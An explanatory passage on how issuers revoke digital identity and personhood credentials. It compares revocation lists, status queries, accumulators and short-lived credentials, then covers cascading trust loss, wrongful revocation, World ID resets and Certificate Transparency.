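Suppose the wallet company wants to cancel Ruth's credential because a thief has her phone. The company can't change the signature it has already made, so the forum needs another way to learn that the credential is no longer valid.

The oldest method is a *revocation list*. The wallet company regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers it has cancelled, and the forum downloads it. The company learns only that the forum downloaded the list, but Ruth has to show a serial number, which sites can use to link her visits.

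With an *online status query*, the forum asks the company about Ruth's credential each time she signs in. The answer is up to date, but the company learns where and when she uses the credential. DigiNotar's logs helped investigators because they recorded the same kind of information. One fix is for Ruth's phone to fetch a recently signed answer and pass it to the forum, so the forum doesn't have to ask the company.

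A *status list credential* is a long, signed string of ones and zeros. Ruth's credential contains her position in the string, and the company changes the digit there to cancel her credential. A list for 131,072 people takes up 16 kilobytes before compression. The company can't tell whose status the forum is checking because the forum downloads the whole list, but Ruth's position still identifies her, just as a serial number would. She can avoid this by using a separate copy of the credential, with its own position, at each site.

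A *cryptographic accumulator* condenses all valid credentials into a single number. In a toy version, Ruth's credential has the number 3, Omar's has 5 and Dana's has 7. All results are remainders after division by 143.

1. The issuer raises 2 to the power 3 × 5 × 7 and publishes the result, 109.
2. Ruth's phone holds a "witness", which is 2 raised to the other members' numbers, 5 × 7. This gives 98. Cubing 98 gives 109, which shows that her 3 is included.
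3. To revoke Omar's credential, the issuer leaves out the 5 and publishes 2 raised to the power 3 × 7, or 57. Omar's old witness still leads to 109, so it fails.
4. Ruth's old witness fails for the same reason. Her phone works out a new one, 128, and cubing it gives 57.

Real accumulators use far larger numbers, and Ruth's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid number and witness without revealing either. This gives her the best privacy of the methods that allow early cancellation. However, every honest member's phone has to update its witness when the issuer removes somebody.

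Finally, the company can issue *short-lived credentials*, which last a day or a week, and refuse to renew Ruth's. Sites then don't need a list.

| Method | Delay once the issuer acts | What it reveals | If the issuer's service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the site gets the next list | A serial number, to sites | The site uses its saved copy |
| Online query | Seconds | Each use, to the issuer | The site must admit everybody or nobody |
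| Status list | Until the site gets the next list | A position number, to sites | The site uses its saved copy |
| Accumulator | Until the site gets the new number | Only that the credential is valid | Proofs against the last number still work |
| Short-lived credential | Until it expires | The time of each renewal, to the issuer | Credentials work until they expire, then honest holders are locked out |

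A site "fails open" if it admits everybody when it can't reach the status service. This is convenient for honest users, but an attacker who controls the connection may be able to get in by blocking the query. A site that "fails closed" turns everybody away, so anyone who can knock out the status service can also shut down every site that depends on it. A forum can reasonably fail open for reading and fail closed for votes.

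### Eleven days of misuse

The delays add up. Suppose that the wallet company publishes a revocation list once a day and the forum keeps each copy for seven days:

1. On day 0, a thief gets the key to Ruth's credential.
2. On day 3, she reports the theft, just after the company has published that day's list.
3. On day 4, the company publishes a list that includes her credential. The forum has just downloaded the previous one.
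4. On day 11, the forum's copy expires and it downloads a new list.

The longest possible misuse is therefore:

time to report + time between lists + time a site keeps its copy = 3 + 1 + 7 = 11 days

| Change | Calculation | Longest misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes every hour | 3 days + 1 hour + 7 days | Just over 10 days |
| The forum keeps each copy for one day | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 days |
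| The company issues one-day credentials instead | 3 + 1 | 4 days |
| The forum makes an online query at each visit | 3 + 0 | About 3 days |

With one-day credentials, the thief can keep renewing until Ruth reports the theft, and the last renewal works for up to another day. In the original example, misuse would last 7.5 days on average if the forum's next download came at a random time in the week after day 4. But a thief who tries several sites can look for one with an old list.

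No status system can shorten the time before somebody notices. That delay was the main problem at DigiNotar, where the false Google certificate existed for 49 days before the first public report. DigiNotar revoked it a day later. The calculation also assumes that the forum checks again. If it checks only when a session begins and sessions last a month, the thief can stay signed in for most of that month after the list has changed.

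### Cancelling a token nobody can trace

All this works only if the issuer knows which credential to cancel. Suppose somebody uses one of Porcelli's anonymous tokens to fill the forum with spam. The issuer signed the token blindly, so it can't identify the spammer, just as it can't track Ruth across the web.

If the issuer learns of the cheat in another way, it can refuse that person more tokens, but the tokens they already hold will work until the epoch ends. Removing the issuer's key would stop those tokens immediately, along with everyone else's. With a million honest holders and 100 cheats, this would cut off 10,000 honest people for each cheat. A site should remove the key only if the issuer itself has broken the rules or lost its key.

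A shorter epoch limits the damage without singling anyone out, but browsers have to visit the issuer more often and an outage does more harm. Porcelli also points out that a token is hidden only among other tokens collected under the same key in the same epoch. A short epoch may leave fewer of them.

The forum can do better if its visitors use a nullifier or another pseudonym that stays the same at one site, because it can then ban the pseudonym without learning the person's name or affecting their accounts elsewhere. Porcelli cites an older system, Nymble, that let sites blacklist anonymous users without learning their internet addresses. However, a stable pseudonym also lets the forum link all of Ruth's visits to each other. A site may prefer to keep casual reading unlinkable and tolerate some abuse, but a stable pseudonym seems worth the loss of privacy for posting or voting.

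### Losses that spread

Withdrawing one vouch can also undo others. Suppose Linus Torvalds has signed Omar's key, Omar has signed Dana's, and Dana has signed Ruth's. If this is Ruth's only path through the kernel's web of trust and Omar's key expires, both Dana and Ruth lose their connection to Torvalds. Neither has done anything wrong, and Dana still stands by her signature on Ruth's key. A second path would keep them connected, provided it is within the kernel's limit of five signatures.

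Signatures can also stop counting when the cryptography behind them is no longer secure. A PGP signature covers a short digest of the statement, and many old signatures used a method called SHA-1 to compute that digest. Researchers have since shown how to make two different statements with the same SHA-1 digest, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. GnuPG no longer treats SHA-1 as secure. Kleine-König, in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, warns that many of the kernel community's signatures date from when people still relied on such methods.

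If the problem is Omar's old signature on Dana's key, he can sign the key again from home, because he has already checked that it is hers. But some signers will have lost their keys, left the project or died. The people whose keys they signed then need signatures from others, whom they usually have to meet. Kleine-König advertised a signing session at a 2025 conference in Nice. Participants registered by sending in their keys beforehand, and anyone who missed the deadline could still come if they brought a passport, a pen and paper slips with their key's fingerprint.

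In Ğ1, even a new vouch can cause somebody to lose their membership. Members must be within five steps of 80% of the referents, the members who have given and received enough certifications. Isenmann notes that one new certification can turn both its giver and its recipient into referents. Suppose there are ten referents and Ruth can reach exactly eight:

1. Two distant members make a new certification and both become referents. Ruth can now reach only 8 of 12, or 67%, and the system removes her.
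2. Her certifications go with her. Dana had exactly five, including Ruth's, and now has four, which is too few.
3. If Dana is removed, anyone who depended on her may be next. The process repeats until everyone left meets the rules.

Automatic removal keeps old fakes from staying in the network on vouches that no longer count, but it can also expel a village of honest people because of something that happened far away in it. A grace period would give honest members time to find new certifiers. It would give fakes the same time, so its length should depend on how much harm a fake member can do during that period.

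### Copies that outlive the original

In Ruth's chain, the forum copied the result of the wallet company's check and put a badge beside her name. Whether it ever hears of a mistake depends on what each party does after enrolment:

| What happens | Who learns of it first | What happens to Ruth's badge |
|---|---|---|
| The passport office cancels her passport | Passport office | Nothing, if the bank read the passport only once |
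| The bank finds that her document was forged | Bank | Nothing, unless the bank tells the wallet company |
| Ruth reports that her phone is stolen | Wallet company | The forum removes it if it checks a new list |
| The forum discovers that she sold her account | Forum | The forum removes it, but a site that copied the badge may not |

The last case resembles a small project that imports another project's Vouch file once and never updates it. A bank's legal right to ask another bank for documents doesn't solve the problem either, because the first bank must have a reason to ask.

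Each issuer could notify the parties that rely on it. Banks and employers can arrange this by contract, but an issuer can notify the forum only if it knows that Ruth uses her credential there, and a personhood credential hides that. The forum could instead ask for proof again, for example every three months. Ruth's phone would prove that her credential is still valid and produce the same nullifier, and the forum would remove her badge if it didn't. This preserves her privacy and also removes the badges of people who have died or abandoned their accounts, although some honest members will lose their badges because they miss the request.

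The forum then has to decide how to treat past uses of the credential. *Aegon* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents read on the web, uses signed receipts from Android phones. If Google revokes a phone's attestation key, new receipts fail, but receipts that have already passed the check remain valid. This makes sense if the key was stolen yesterday and last year's receipts are genuine, but less sense if the credential was false from the start, because every vote cast with it was false too. A useful revocation therefore includes a reason and, where possible, the date from which the credential was bad. Even then, the forum can't remove a false vote if its voting system deliberately separates votes from voters.

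### Cancelling the wrong person

Issuers make mistakes when they withdraw credentials, just as they do when they grant them. Suppose that 1,000 of an issuer's million members are cheats, and that its fraud detector flags 90% of cheats and 1% of honest members. The detector will flag 900 cheats and 9,990 honest people. If the issuer revokes every flagged credential, about 11 out of 12 revocations will be wrong.

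The issuer should therefore start with a step it can reverse. Google has a separate status for suspended attestation keys, and the same idea would suit people's credentials. An issuer could suspend Ruth's credential immediately after a report of theft, then wait for stronger evidence before cancelling it. A suspension can still do harm if it covers the day of a vote, and someone who wants to silence Ruth may file a false report, so suspending a credential should also require some evidence.

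To appeal, Ruth needs a way to show who she is that doesn't depend on the disputed credential. The bank can look at her passport again. An anonymous issuer may have nothing to compare her with, and in a web of trust she may have to go back to the friends whose vouches no longer count. An issuer should also tell people why it rejected them and have someone who didn't make the decision hear the appeal. This is especially important if many sites accept the same credential, because one mistake can exclude Ruth from all of them.

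Recovery can weaken the limit of one credential per person. Worldcoin's *Further Reading*, part of the documentation for the second version of World ID, describes a reset for people whose ID has been lost or stolen. The user visits an Orb again to get a new ID, and the old one stops working. Each site then receives a new nullifier for that user. An honest user may be locked out of an existing account, so the documentation recommends a second way to sign in. But a banned user can return to the forum as an apparent newcomer, and someone who has voted in a poll may be able to vote again.

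The rules allowed one reset every 14 days, or about 26 a year. A person could vote at most twice in a poll that closes within two weeks, but could repeatedly collect a bonus that a site gives to each new member. The accounts in World's fourth version should reduce this problem, because a user can replace a stolen key without replacing the whole identity. If a full reset is necessary, a site could impose a waiting period before it accepts the new nullifiers.

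### Logs that outsiders can watch

DigiNotar's own records didn't show the false Google certificate, and Google had no way to look for it. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after breaches like this one, puts certificates in public logs. Chrome has required it for new website certificates since 2018. It works as follows:

1. Before a site uses a certificate, the issuer sends it to several logs, run by different organisations.
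2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises.
4. Google, or a monitoring service that it hires, searches the logs for certificates with its name that it never requested.

The log's operator can add entries but can't quietly change or delete old ones. Each entry has a short digital fingerprint. A program combines the fingerprints in pairs and keeps combining the results in pairs until one is left, which the operator signs. Changing any entry would change the final fingerprint. In a log of about a million entries, 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a certificate is included. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so monitors need to compare what they have seen.

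If such a system had existed in 2011, a browser that enforced it would have rejected the false certificate unless the intruder had published it in a log. If the intruder had published it, Google could have noticed it within a day or so, instead of waiting 49 days for a user's warning. Someone would still have had to revoke the certificate, because a log exposes false certificates but doesn't revoke them.

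This works less well for credentials of humanness. Google knows which certificates it has requested, but if a dishonest issuer invents a person, no real person exists to notice and complain. World's public registry has this limit, as WorldDAO explains. In the version World's white paper describes, anyone can see the enrolled keys, and a proof shows that they were added to the list correctly, but nothing proves that each came from an Orb. The white paper, as WorldDAO reproduces it, lists secretly generated World IDs among the threats.

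Outsiders can still use a public list to find large frauds. They could compare the number of new keys with the number of Orbs in service, or look for a sudden rise on a day when most locations were closed. But an issuer that adds a few false people each day would probably escape notice. World's white paper also proposes in-person audits of enrolment sites, where an inspector could compare the number of people in the queue with the number of credentials issued.
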